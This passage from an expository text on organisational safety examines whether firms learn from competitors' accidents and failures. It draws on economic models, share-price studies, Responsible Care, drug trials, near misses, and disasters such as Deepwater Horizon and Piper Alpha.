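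Sharing information does not always improve security. In a second example, firms that receive shared information cut their own security spending so much that breaches become slightly more likely, though their total costs still fall. An industry body that judged its success by members' savings could miss the added risk of breaches.

The larger difficulty arises when firms can choose how much to share. In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of shared security replaces a dollar of a firm's own spending. Suppose each firm would spend 10 if it were alone, and firm 2 shares half of what it learns. If firm 1 shares nothing, firm 2 spends the full 10, so firm 1 receives 5 and has to spend only 5 itself. If firm 1 also shares half, firm 2 cuts its spending to about 6.7. Firm 1 then receives only 3.3 and has to spend 6.7, which is 1.7 more than if it had shared nothing, for the same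 level of security. Gordon and colleagues conclude that neither firm will share anything without some further incentive.

They reach this result in a model without rivalry for customers. Neither firm gains or loses directly when the other suffers a breach, so s and g are both zero. They acknowledge that a firm that profits from a rival's breach has an obvious reason to withhold information, but set that reason aside to study subtler ones.

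As a remedy, they propose that the association charge each firm for the losses that other members actually suffer, and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses those members would expect if every firm spent and shared at the best level for the group. In the simple rule, the charge raises s until it includes the rival's whole loss. This would be hard to put into practice, because the association would have to verify every loss and know how vulnerable each member was.

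Gal-Or and Ghose focus on how customers respond when firms share security information. In their model, firms choose how much to spend on security and how much to share, and then compete on price. Customers have more confidence in a firm that receives this information from a competitor, which raises demand. But a firm that shares also risks a leak about its own breaches, which drives customers away.

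In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, sharing information and spending on security reinforce each other. When one firm shares more, the other also shares more and spends more, whereas in the model by Gordon and colleagues it would spend less. Firms share some information but never all of it, because Gal-Or and Ghose assume that leaks do more harm than sharing does good when firms share nearly everything. If cooperation made customers less confident, firms would share nothing.

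They find that firms share more when their products are close substitutes. Sharing raises the competitor's demand, so the competitor can charge more, which lets the sharing firm raise its own price. The benefit is greatest where price competition would otherwise be fiercest. The result is surprising because close competitors stand to win the most customers from each other's accidents, which gives them a reason to withhold information.

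Neither prediction is clearly right. Gal-Or and Ghose account for customers who switch after a leak, but not for a breach that halts a firm's operations, as an accident can when it closes a factory or grounds an airline. Their result may therefore apply better to software companies than to paint makers. In their model, part of the profit that encourages firms to share comes from higher prices, which makes competition law an awkward obstacle.

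### Whether rivals gain or lose from an accident

Researchers can use share prices to estimate whether s is larger than g. After an accident, they compare the price of a rival's shares with the price they would have expected from the movement of the whole market. They treat the difference, called the abnormal return, as investors' estimate of how the accident will affect the rival's profits.

*The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) separated the gain to rival airlines when passengers switch to them after a crash from the harm to all airlines when people fly less. It related each rival's abnormal stock return to how far its markets overlapped with those of the airline that had crashed. Switching should benefit the rivals with the most overlap, while harm to all airlines should appear in the constant term, the predicted return for an airline with no overlap.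 The study found evidence of both effects. An airline therefore has the least commercial reason to help competitors that fly the same routes, even though it may have the most useful things to tell them.

Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, found that after large-scale disasters, share prices fell at rival airlines as well as at the airline that crashed. When a crash is bad enough, rivals seem to lose more from passengers' fear of flying than they gain from passengers switching to them.

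The chemical industry provides evidence of how spillovers change over time. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The American industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that all its members had to adopt. Barnett and King examined 92 other chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000 and their effect on the shares of 735 firms. They measured how much a typical accident cost other firms with plants in the same branch of the industry over five days:

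| Period | Fall in other firms' share prices |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

For a company worth $1 billion, a fall of 1.1% is $11 million. These figures already include the value of any customers the company might gain, so they correspond to s − g. In the years after Bhopal, an account that cut the chance of one such accident by five percentage points would have been worth about $550,000 to that company, before subtracting the cost of disclosing it.

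Earlier research that Barnett and King cite found large spillovers elsewhere. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company that recalled them. Nuclear operators also came to see their fates as linked after the Three Mile Island accident.

The figures for the chemical industry are less reliable than they look, because only about 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal and a comparison of periods in one industry cannot isolate the effect of a single programme. Barnett and King did test whether public alarm had simply faded with time, and found no significant evidence that it had.

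Spillovers to other firms' share prices were smaller when the firm that had the accident belonged to the Responsible Care programme. But when another firm had an accident, members' shares were no better protected than non-members'. Barnett and King argue that members' accidents caused less alarm because members had told the public more about their plants, through tours and meetings with local officials, and had coordinated their responses to accidents.

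If that is right, the programme may have weakened a reason to share safety information. Suppose better public relations halve s from 100 to 50, while g stays at 20. Sharing is then worth 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, which is less than the cost of 2. A firm that would have helped its rival avoid an accident no longer does so, because the accident would now do the firm less harm.

### Responsible Care and the free-rider problem

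A chemical company could benefit from a calmer public without doing much of the work Responsible Care required. The program had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but a board member of the industry association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the program's first decade, members assessed their own progress and the association expelled nobody for failing to comply.

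In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members improved faster than other firms. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 American chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

Members of Responsible Care did not improve faster than non-members. In one set of regressions they improved more slowly, and in another, which controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report great progress under Responsible Care even if the programme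 had contributed nothing.

King and Lenox's explanation is free riding. Poor performers may join to hide among better ones, since outsiders cannot easily tell members apart. A firm that has joined may also do less, because membership already protects it from criticism. The same reasoning applies to accident reports, since each member would like the others to describe their failures candidly while it withholds its own.

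King and Lenox contrast this with the nuclear industry, where a regulator backed the operators' association. They also warn that members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The most important limitation for safety is that they measured routine pollution, and a firm could neglect its emissions while working hard to prevent explosions.

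Later studies suggest that this distinction matters. Firms choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members in ways unrelated to the programme. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran tried to correct for this by looking for pressures that pushed firms to join but did not directly affect the outcome they studied. The programme again did badly on pollution, where *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found it counterproductive. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covered 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, found that participation improved safety.

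The accident result depends on the assumption that pressure from pollution regulators affected accidents only by encouraging firms to join. That may not be true, because a firm under such pressure might also replace its leaking valves, which would prevent some accidents whether or not it joined. If both results are right, this may be because explosions make the news and routine emissions seldom do, so members had more reason to help one another prevent explosions.

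In 2005 the association stopped relying on self-assessment and made independent certification compulsory for every participant, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of accidents at Responsible Care plants.

### What drug companies do with rivals' failures

Drug developers have much less freedom to keep quiet about their failures. They must register clinical trials publicly, and when they abandon a drug, they usually announce it in a press release or financial filing. Specialist services track these announcements and alert competitors.

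In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) observed firms' decisions directly, which is not possible in studies of accident rates. He followed drugs in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. These trials are usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. He measured how much more often a company abandoned its own project after a competitor's drug had failed.

| Competitor's failed drug | Change in the rate at which firms abandoned their own projects |
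|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | More than doubled |
| Different disease, same mechanism | Rose by 18% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No effect on average |

The last row comes closest to a pure gain in customers. A competitor's failure leaves a larger market for the remaining firms, but Krieger found that this encouraged them to continue only where there were few competitors to begin with. When the failure pointed to a technical problem, that warning outweighed the larger market.

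In 2018, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacodastat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same mechanism, citing Incyte's failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of its own version, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

Two drugs that work the same way may fail for the same reason at about the same time, without either company learning from the other. Krieger checked for this by separately examining projects that were less likely to have failed on their own, and the pattern held. He estimates that learning from competitors redirected more than $2 billion of research spending.

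This is vicarious learning in the strict sense. But drug companies' quick response to bad news is weak evidence that firms would respond as readily to published accident reports, because a company saves money by abandoning a doomed drug, while a paint maker has to spend money to fit sensors to its tanks.

Even in the drug industry, companies disclose failures less readily than successes. In *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues studied a 2017 rule from the US Food and Drug Administration that strengthened the duty to publish trial results. Before the rule, companies reported the results of 85% of successful phase II trials and 60% of unsuccessful ones. Afterwards, they reported 92% and 75%. The rule narrowed the gap from 25 percentage points to 17.

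The rule may also have slowed research. The median phase II trial took about 700 days before the rule and about 900 days after it. Among cancer trials that had been running for two years, the average number of active sites fell from about eight to fewer than four. Cunningham and colleagues think companies were waiting to learn from one another's results. Gordon and colleagues predicted that firms would free ride in this way when they could count on receiving information from others.

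Rising costs or other changes after 2017 could explain part of the slowdown. But only after the rule took effect were companies less likely to start a phase II trial when many of their competitors' related trials had finished but not yet reported results. Higher costs alone would not explain this pattern.

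## Which outside failures get noticed

Some services alert drug developers when a rival's trial fails, but few safety managers have anything similar. If other firms and agencies publish several hundred accident reports a year and the safety manager at Marlow Paints has time to read twenty, the manager learns nothing from the rest, even though they are public.

Ocasio (1997) built a theory of the firm around this limit, drawing on Herbert Simon's argument that organizations influence managers' decisions by directing their attention. If that is right, whether Marlow's manager hears about a fire elsewhere depends less on her diligence than on which journals the firm buys and what her boss asks about.

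People also tend to come across lessons from failure when they aren't looking for them. *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice*, which is about individuals, not firms, suggests that people may intuitively ignore such lessons. A firm that wants to cut costs will look for firms that have cut theirs, but nobody at Marlow has a reason to look for static electricity fires at other firms until Marlow has had one itself.

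### What the chemical industry paid attention to

Hoffman and Ocasio (2001), in *Not All Events Are Attended Equally*, compared eight environmental events to see which the American chemical industry noticed. They picked four famous events and matched each with a similar one. They measured the industry's attention by counting articles about each event in *Chemical Week*, a trade journal, and used the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* to measure attention outside the industry.

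| Event | *Chemical Week* articles within a year | *New York Times* articles within a year | Whom outsiders held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Silent Spring*, a book on pesticides (1962) | 10 | 21 | Chemical makers |
| *The Limits to Growth*, a book on economic growth (1972) | 1 | 14 | Industrial society in general |
| Love Canal toxic waste (1978) | 10 | 35 | Hooker Chemical and its industry |
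| Cuyahoga River fire (1969) | 0 | 0 | The city of Cleveland |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill (1989) | 2 | 124 | Exxon, an oil company |
| *Burmah Agate* oil spill (1979) | 0 | 31 | Nobody in the chemical industry |
| First Earth Day (1970) | 3 | 31 | Large companies, including chemical makers |
| Earth Day anniversary (1990) | 6 | 33 | Chemical makers, but mostly as supporters |

The size of the event does not explain these counts. Both tankers spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil, but *Chemical Week* covered only one of them. General news coverage does not explain them either, since the *New York Times* ran as many articles on the *Burmah Agate* as on the first Earth Day.

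Blame better explains which failures get noticed. The Cuyahoga caught fire because firms along the river had dumped oily waste into it, but Cleveland's newspaper named no company and treated the fire as an embarrassment to the city. At Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls built around a dump holding 21,800 tons of chemical waste, the press blamed Hooker Chemical from the start. Within a week, the *New York Times* had also published a list of other New York firms that used toxic chemicals.

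Hoffman and Ocasio conclude that an industry notices an event when outsiders hold it responsible, or when its own members worry about how the event will make them look. The chemical industry noticed the *Exxon Valdez* spill for the second reason. Chemical companies had not caused the spill, but Exxon's chemical subsidiary had developed dispersants to break up the oil, and coverage in *Chemical Week* was mainly about whether such products worked. According to the study, members worry more when the event involves powerful organizations or threatens the industry's main products.

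*Chemical Week* gave lasting attention only to *Silent Spring* and Love Canal, where the industry and its critics disputed what the event meant, and much of its coverage was about that dispute. In its first long article on Love Canal, the journal argued that similar circumstances were unlikely to arise elsewhere in the country, but there turned out to be thousands of other abandoned waste sites. It later started a monthly feature on managing hazardous waste, which was probably more useful to plant managers than its editorials defending Hooker.

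The study has some weaknesses as evidence about firms. It tracks what trade journalists noticed, which may differ from what plant managers noticed, and only Love Canal was plainly a chemical company's own failure. The explanation based on image is also partly circular, because the only evidence that the industry was worried comes from the articles that the worry is supposed to explain. Hoffman and Ocasio acknowledge this problem but think the explanation based on blame is better supported, because accusations appeared in the newspapers before *Chemical Week* covered the events. However, a weekly journal will usually cover events later than a daily newspaper anyway. They present their conclusions as hypotheses for others to test.

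If the hypotheses are right, firms notice the accidents that threaten their reputations, which are not always the ones they could learn the most from. Journal space and managers' time are limited, so a notorious disaster displaces smaller events. Suppose a loose cable at another paint plant causes a spark that burns out harmlessly in an empty tank. The tank and cable are intact, and the workers can describe what they did. An explosion would have made the front page, but it might have destroyed all of that evidence.

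### Failures that have vanished from view

Some failures are hard to notice because the firm that failed no longer exists. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell points out that the organizations observable today are the survivors of a larger group, and that books and the business press concentrate on the most successful of them. Denrell calls the result undersampling of failure. It makes risky practices in particular look better than they are, because such practices tend to produce either very good or very bad results, and the firms with very bad results are no longer observed.

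Suppose that 200 paint makers start out alike. Half of them inspect their cables every month and, to keep the arithmetic simple, never have a fire. Each earns $1 million over ten years. The other half never inspect, which saves each of them $200,000. Eighty of these have no fire and earn $1.2 million each. The other twenty have a fire and close, each with a total loss of $1 million.

| | Firms that inspect | Firms that never inspect |
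|---|---|---|
| Firms at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Firms still open after ten years | 100 | 80 |
| Average profit of the firms still open | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Fires at the firms still open | 0 | 0 |
| Average profit of all the firms | $1 million | $760,000 |
| Fires at all the firms | 0 | 20 |

If Marlow's managers studied only the 180 firms still open, they would find that those without inspections earned 20% more than those with them. None of the 180 had ever had a fire, so skipping inspections would look safe as well as profitable. If the managers also counted the 20 closed firms, they would find that firms without inspections earned an average of $760,000, or 24% less than firms with them, and that one in five uninspected plants had burned.

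Hearing about a few of the fires would not correct the mistake. If the managers knew of eight closed firms as well as the 80 survivors, the average profit without inspections would be $1 million, the same as with inspections. Inspections would look worth the money only if the managers knew of a ninth closed firm.

In this example the risky practice is worse, but Denrell's argument also applies to practices that make no difference on average. If each burned firm had finished the decade with a profit of $200,000 instead of a loss, both groups would have averaged $1 million, and skipping inspections would still have looked better in a study of the survivors.

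Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes how Denrell applied this to the popular advice that a company should focus on one core business. Many successful companies have done so, but some focused companies have performed very badly, and he gave Kodak and Xerox as examples. When he asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had studied failures too, they said no, because they were interested in success. Denrell also thinks that better data would not fully solve the problem, because people tend to call much the same decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly.

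Denrell shows that this bias can arise, but not how large it is in any real industry. It probably matters less for accidents at big companies, which usually survive them, as Exxon survived its oil spill. But a failure can also go unnoticed when the firm survives. If the 20 paint makers had stayed in business and settled quietly with their injured workers, as Marlow's competitor did, observers would have been just as badly misled about the risk of fire.

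### Banks that failed and banks that nearly did

If failed firms are hard to learn from because they disappear, firms that nearly failed should be easier to learn from. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, tested this by examining whether American commercial banks were more likely to survive when other banks or thrifts (savings institutions that lend mainly for housing) had failed or nearly failed.

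Kim and Miner used banks' ratings to identify those that had come close to failing. *Organizational Learning from Extreme Performance Experience* (Kim, Kim and Miner, 2009) later built on that approach to study what banks learned from their own histories. In that study, a bank counted as failed if it was liquidated or if another bank took it over with financial help from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A bank counted as recovered if its rating, on a scale from 1 to 300, stayed below 125 for at least two quarters in a row and then rose above that level. The study covered 2,696 banks founded between 1984 and 1998, of which 259 failed.

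The rating combines measures such as a bank's capital, earnings and asset quality. The FDIC keeps its official ratings confidential, but a private company calculates a close equivalent, which the later study used. Outsiders can therefore tell that a bank is in trouble while it is still open.

Kim and Miner found that banks gained more from other banks' near-failures than from their failures. They explain, based partly on what people in the industry told them, that competitors forget a failed bank once it disappears, while people at a bank that recovers can still describe what went wrong and what they did about it.

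Thrifts' failures and near-failures, however, were equally useful to banks. Kim and Miner infer that the value of each kind of event depends on the industry it comes from. A thrift's remedy may seldom suit a bank, which would remove the main advantage of a near-failure.

Banks learned more from local events than from distant ones, whether the events happened at banks or at thrifts. Kim and Miner's explanation is that bankers can find out more about an institution in their own market and use more of what they find.

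The local result has other possible explanations. When a bank fails, its neighbours may pick up its customers and become more likely to survive without learning anything. But this cannot easily explain why near-failures helped more than failures did, because a bank that recovers keeps competing. A recovering local economy might explain it, since it would both lift a troubled bank's rating and protect the banks around it. The later study controlled for unemployment, income and property prices, but only at the state level, which would miss a recovery in a single town.

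Kim and colleagues also found that a bank's own recoveries reduced its risk of failure only once it had been through enough of them, and that a small number increased that risk. They suggest that managers with little experience to compare may credit the wrong decision for a recovery and then repeat that decision.

### When a near miss looks like proof of safety

A troubled bank leaves a record of at least half a year of bad ratings. When two aircraft almost collide on a taxiway, the danger lasts a few seconds and both crews carry on as normal, so other airlines won't know about it unless someone reports it.

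In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) examined American airlines between 1990 and 2007. They used a regression designed for counts of rare events, with a separate effect for each airline. Airlines improved after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those that gave no clear warning of it.

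*U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, a summary from Georgetown University's McDonough School of Business, reports on a study by researchers including two from Georgetown. Airlines learned from a near miss only if it fell into a category they already recognised and they knew that events in that category had caused accidents before. They therefore did not learn from new kinds of near miss.

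Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that organizations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. Chance helps prevent harm in a near miss, but people tend to credit the way they work. They then see the event as a success, and a firm that believes its safeguards worked has little reason to look for better ones.

In March 2000 the pilots of Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank, California. The plane went through a metal blast fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Investigators concluded that the accident would probably not have happened on a longer runway. Pilots had used this kind of approach before without harm. An airline could have taken each earlier landing as a warning of how little runway was left, but could just as easily have taken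 it as reassurance that the approach worked.

Counting near misses does not settle which interpretation is right. The Georgetown summary describes a month of surveillance at four airports, where no aircraft collided on the taxiways but some came within three seconds of a possible collision:

| Airport | Near collisions | Aircraft interactions | Near collisions per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
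| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30 |
| Minneapolis–St Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9 |
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8 |
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5 |

Memphis's rate was nearly six times JFK's. Its ground traffic may have been more dangerous, or its controllers may have been better at moving aircraft safely in tight spaces. With so few events, the difference could also be partly due to chance. An airline that did not fly to Memphis would have even less information to explain it.

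The finding about near misses without clear warnings also has two possible explanations. Airlines may have overlooked real dangers, as Madsen and colleagues believe, or some of those events may have carried little danger, in which case the airlines were right to spend their time on others. The accident figures would look the same either way. The positive results need some caution too, because Bennett and Snyder showed that regressions on past accidents can show apparent learning even when the data are random. That problem is less likely to explain why one kind of near miss helped and another did not.

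Managers can also overlook a danger because it is familiar. Mitsuhashi (2012) studied errors at Japanese firms that operate nuclear power plants and found support for the idea that managers neglect an outside event when it is almost identical to one they already know about. He offers this as a reason why organizations repeat others' errors. Together with the airline results, this suggests that managers notice a failure most readily when it is familiar enough to seem dangerous but not so familiar that they think they have already dealt with it. If managers ignore a fourth report of the same loose cable, they miss its most useful information, which is that the remedy adopted after the first three is not working.

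## How firms judge whether a rival's failure applies to them

After a safety manager notices a rival's accident, she still has to decide how much it reveals about her own plant. Two competent people can read the same report and disagree about this, and a short calculation shows where they differ.

### How much a rival's accident should count

Marlow Paints can estimate its own rate of fires by combining its records with a competitor's:

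estimated rate = (a + own events + w × rival events) ÷ (b + own runs + w × rival runs)

A run is one use of the process, such as mixing one batch of paint. The similarity weight w is 0 if Marlow's safety manager ignores the competitor and 1 if she treats its tanks as if they were her own.

The numbers a and b represent what she believed before she looked at any records, as if she had already seen a events in b runs. With a = 1 and b = 1,000, she expects at first about one fire in every 1,000 batches. With a = 10 and b = 10,000, she would expect the same rate, but new records would change her estimate less because they would make up a smaller share of the total.

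The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. It assumes that fires happen independently at a constant rate, and that a gamma distribution, a common curve for uncertain rates, describes the manager's initial uncertainty. Each new record then adds its number of events to a and its number of runs to b. Raising the likelihood of the competitor's record to the power w multiplies both of that record's numbers by w.

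Suppose Marlow has had no fires in 2,000 batches and the competitor has had three in 1,000.

| Similarity weight | Calculation | Estimated fires per 1,000 batches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 ÷ 3,000 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 ÷ 3,500 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 4 ÷ 4,000 | 1.0 |

The highest estimate is three times the lowest, although all three are based on the same records and prior belief. When people at Marlow argue about whether the competitor's plant is comparable, they are arguing about the value of w.

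Such an argument can be settled without agreeing on an exact number. If a fire costs $20,000, and a sensor that prevents every fire costs $10 per batch, the sensor pays for itself once the fire rate exceeds 0.5 per 1,000 batches, which happens when w exceeds 0.2. The engineer who wants the sensor therefore has to show only that the competitor's record deserves more than a fifth of the weight of Marlow's own, not that the two plants are alike.

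In the coal-mine study, a fatal accident elsewhere had only about 0.015 times as much effect on a mine's accident rate as one at the mine itself. That figure doesn't measure what managers thought, but if Marlow's manager used it as her weight, her estimate would rise only from 0.33 to 0.35, and she would not buy the sensor.

The same weight applies to the competitor's uneventful batches and its fires, but a manager can easily break this rule without noticing. She might cite the industry's thousands of safe batches as evidence that the process is sound, then explain that the plants with fires were special cases. If she counts all 1,000 of the competitor's batches but none of its fires, her estimate falls to 0.25, which no single value of w could produce from these records.

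She also needs to know how many batches the competitor ran, which accident reports often leave out. If the competitor's three fires had happened over 10,000 batches, giving them full weight would produce an estimate of 4 ÷ 13,000, or 0.31 per 1,000, slightly lower than if she had never heard of the competitor. The fires would then be mildly reassuring evidence about the rate, though they would still be worth reading about for their causes.

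### Distancing through differencing

People at a real plant list how they differ from the rival rather than writing down a value for the weight w, and as the list grows, w can fall close to zero without anyone having decided that it should. Cook and Woods named this habit in *Distancing Through Differencing* and illustrated it with a chemical fire at a large factory that made high-technology products.

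The fire broke out during maintenance on a machine in the factory's clean room. Safety systems detected the fire and put it out by shutting off the flow of reactants to the machine.

An earlier event could have warned managers, safety officers and workers of the danger, but they all concentrated on how its place, people, organization and circumstances differed from their own. Some of these differences were real and some were imagined. Even the real ones could have no bearing on whether a machine catches fire, but they probably did more to convince people that the event did not apply to them, since anyone who checked would have found that they were true.

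This organization was effective by almost all standards, so incompetence is a poor explanation for what happened. A well-run factory may even be more likely to make this mistake, because its staff have good reason to believe they are better than most.

Firms that distance themselves from a rival's failure sometimes still act on it. Woods told the U.S. Senate in 2003 that people who focus on differences see either no lessons for their own work or only narrow ones. Suppose the competitor's fire had started on a night shift with no supervisor present, and Marlow responded by putting a supervisor on its own night shift. That would meet the strict definition of vicarious learning, but it wouldn't fix Marlow's loose cables.

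The hearing was about the future of NASA, which had lost the space shuttle Columbia earlier that year. Woods argued that NASA had distanced itself from its own earlier flights, on which foam had struck the shuttle. Staff came to treat the damage as a maintenance matter that affected how soon the shuttle could fly again, and did not revise that view as evidence accumulated. He expected readers of the accident report to repeat the mistake. They could say that their technology or managers were different, that they cared more about safety, or that they had already fixed that particular fault.

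He also noted that people at NASA had used what looked like technical analysis to justify conclusions they had already reached, instead of testing tentative ones. An engineer can misuse a list of differences between her plant and a rival's in the same way. If she has already decided that the rival's failure is not relevant, she will find differences to support that view, because no two plants are identical. She is less likely to list the differences that make her own plant more dangerous, such as larger tanks or less experienced staff.

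Woods's remedy was never to discard an event because it looks different on the surface, since every event contains some information about general patterns. Taken literally, this would set w above zero for every accident. The rule is good for someone deciding whether to finish reading a report, but it is little help to a manager who has several hundred reports and must choose which twenty to read.

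The chemical fire is better evidence of how people discount a warning than of how often they are wrong to do so. Cook and Woods knew that the earlier judgement was mistaken because a fire followed. If another factory had dismissed a similar warning and avoided a fire, whether through luck or good judgement, researchers would have had no reason to study it.

### Blaming the victim in order to feel safe

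Some of the apparent difference between a firm and its failed rival comes from knowing that the rival failed. In the typical experiment on hindsight bias, as Woods described it to the U.S. Senate, two groups judge the same behaviour. One group learns that it ended badly, and the other that it ended well or neutrally. The first group consistently finds more fault with the behaviour, even when the experimenters warn them that knowing the outcome may affect their judgement.

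Knowing about the failure makes a rival look worse than it was. The competitor's decision to stop monthly cable inspections was one of perhaps a dozen small cost cuts, and nothing had gone wrong for a year before the fire, but now the decision looks reckless. Marlow's managers compare it with their own cost cuts, which still look prudent because they have not ended in a fire.

Defensive attribution is the tendency to blame a victim's own conduct in order to feel safe. If the two burned workers were careless, a careful worker has little to fear, but if they did everything properly and the cable had failed inside its sheath, anyone standing beside that tank could have been burned. Blaming carelessness is more comforting, so people are inclined to accept that explanation on less evidence. Hindsight bias occurs without this motive, even in people who have no connection with the danger.

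The motive can also have the opposite effect. In experiments that the psychologist Kelly Shaver published in 1970, people who felt similar to the person responsible for an accident blamed that person less. They may have imagined others judging them for the same mistake. A paint maker that feels superior to its competitor may therefore blame the competitor's carelessness, while one that sees itself as similar may prefer to blame bad luck, and in both cases the firm is left with no reason to inspect its own cables.

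It is hard to tell how far these findings apply to companies, because a firm's judgement about a rival passes through engineers, managers and lawyers, who may correct one another's biases or share them. Some also have motives unrelated to feeling safe. A lawyer, for example, may object to a memo saying the competitor's fire could happen at Marlow, because an injured worker could later produce it in court. Some explanations that blame the victim are also correct. After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018, it was reasonable to ask about the pilots' actions and the airline's maintenance, although some people focused almost entirely on those questions.

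### Oil companies after Deepwater Horizon

Public hearings sometimes force executives to explain why a rival's accident would not have happened to them. On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers. On 15 June, while oil was still flowing into the sea, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives questioned executives from BP and its competitors ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell. The competitors' executives said their companies would have drilled the well differently.

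The subcommittee had also obtained the companies' plans for responding to an oil spill, which were nearly identical to BP's. Edward Markey, who chaired the hearing, put the overlap at 90%. Like BP's plan, three of the others discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf of Mexico.

The walruses in their spill plans embarrassed the executives but did not disprove what they had said about drilling. A company can design safer wells than BP and still have no idea what to do when one blows out. The rivals may have been justified in giving BP's accident a low weight as evidence about their own chance of a blowout. But they should have given it a weight close to 1 as evidence about their ability to stop a spill, because they were relying on much the same plan that was then failing for BP.

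Even on drilling, the causes of the accident went beyond the design of one well. Aloisio and Marais (2020), in *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, extracted 25 findings from two investigation reports on the disaster. Several concern the crew, contractors and regulators:

- A pressure test gave a worrying result. The crew ran a second test by a different method and wrongly concluded that the well was sound.
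- Tests at Halliburton, the cement contractor, showed that the cement mixture would be unstable. Investigators did not believe that the company ever told BP.
- The blowout preventer, the last defence against an uncontrolled flow, could fail if people acted too late, because the flow might by then exceed what its designers had allowed for.
- The regulator's three regional offices applied its policies inconsistently, and it did not require companies to identify all their safety-critical equipment and tasks.

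A rival with better-trained crews would have been less likely to misread the pressure test that preceded the Deepwater Horizon blowout. But it had the same regulator in the Gulf, and its blowout preventers also depended on people acting in time. To claim that the accident could not have happened to it, the rival would have had to show that its own practices made up for those weaknesses.

Executives' testimony at a hearing is also poor evidence of what their engineers believe. The government had suspended deepwater drilling in May, and the four companies had an interest in presenting BP as an exception. In July they committed $1 billion to build a shared system for containing deepwater blowouts. Pressure from Congress and the desire to resume drilling may have influenced that decision as much as any lesson they drew from BP's failure.

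### When people prefer an outsider's knowledge

People do not always seem to distance themselves from competitors, since they sometimes seek out competitors' ideas. Menon, Thompson and Choi (2006), in *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge*, found that the more threatened people felt by a rival outside their organization, the more they pursued that rival's knowledge, whereas the more threatened they felt by a rival inside it, the more they avoided what that rival knew.

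*Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge*, Chicago Booth's summary of the research, reports that the participants were MBA students who wrote about their own experiences of rivalry, responded to various scenarios, and decided how much time and money to spend learning about particular ideas. The explanation offered is status, since an employee who adopts a colleague's idea appears to defer to someone competing for the same promotion, whereas adopting a competitor's idea looks like vigilance. Participants who first wrote a few sentences about a quality they valued in themselves became more open to colleagues' ideas and less eager for outsiders'.

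This is hard to reconcile with the view that firms reject outside lessons out of pride. It also suggests that a factory could have more trouble learning from an accident at a sister plant, whose manager is competing for the same promotion, than from one at another company.

But Menon and colleagues studied reactions to good ideas, not to accident reports. A competitor's successful product threatens a firm, which gives its managers a reason to find out how the competitor succeeded. A fire at a competitor is more likely to make them feel better about their own firm. It may have the same effect as the sentences about a valued quality, which made participants feel secure and less interested in what outsiders knew. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and a serious accident that frightens the whole industry might have the opposite effect.

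Drug companies provide stronger evidence that firms can weigh rivals' failures sensibly. The companies in Krieger's study reacted to a rival's failed drug when it shared their own drug's biological mechanism but not, on average, when it only treated the same disease. In effect, they weighted failures by similarity, based largely on whether the cause was likely to be present in their own drug. They had scientists who could make that judgement and a financial reason to get it right.

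### A test for a relevant difference

Firms can also make the opposite mistake by treating another site's experience as more relevant than it is. According to Crawley's *Historic Incidents That Illustrate the Breaches in Defence in Depth*, a set of teaching notes for chemical engineers, the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea stood on a structure designed for the wind and waves of the Gulf of Mexico. Conditions in the North Sea were different, and the structure began to suffer fatigue failures after five years instead of the intended 50.

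Extra bracing solved that problem, but the structure could not easily take more load. When the regulator called for more water to fight fires, the operator had to choose between adding pumps, which would have increased the fatigue, and dividing the production area with fire walls. It chose the walls, which spoiled the design's natural ventilation. In 1988 leaking fuel formed a large flammable cloud in the poorly ventilated space. The explosion and fire that followed killed 167 people. Crawley calls his account of the disaster a personal view, because some of the evidence is at the bottom of the sea. If he is right, the decision to treat two seas as the same contributed to the disaster.

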